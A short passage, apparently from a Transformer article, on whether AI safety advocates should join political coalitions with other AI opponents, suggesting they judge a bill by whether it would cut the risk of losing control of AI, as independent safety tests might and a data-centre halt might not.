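It is harder for safety advocates to decide how closely to work with people who oppose AI for other reasons. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that safety advocates' concerns would be left out if they avoided politics. Leicht expects larger groups to push those concerns aside even if safety advocates take part. Before joining such a coalition, an advocate could ask whether its bill would reduce the risk of losing control of AI even if Congress dropped every clause on foreign countries. A requirement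 for independent safety tests probably would, but a halt to new data centres might not.
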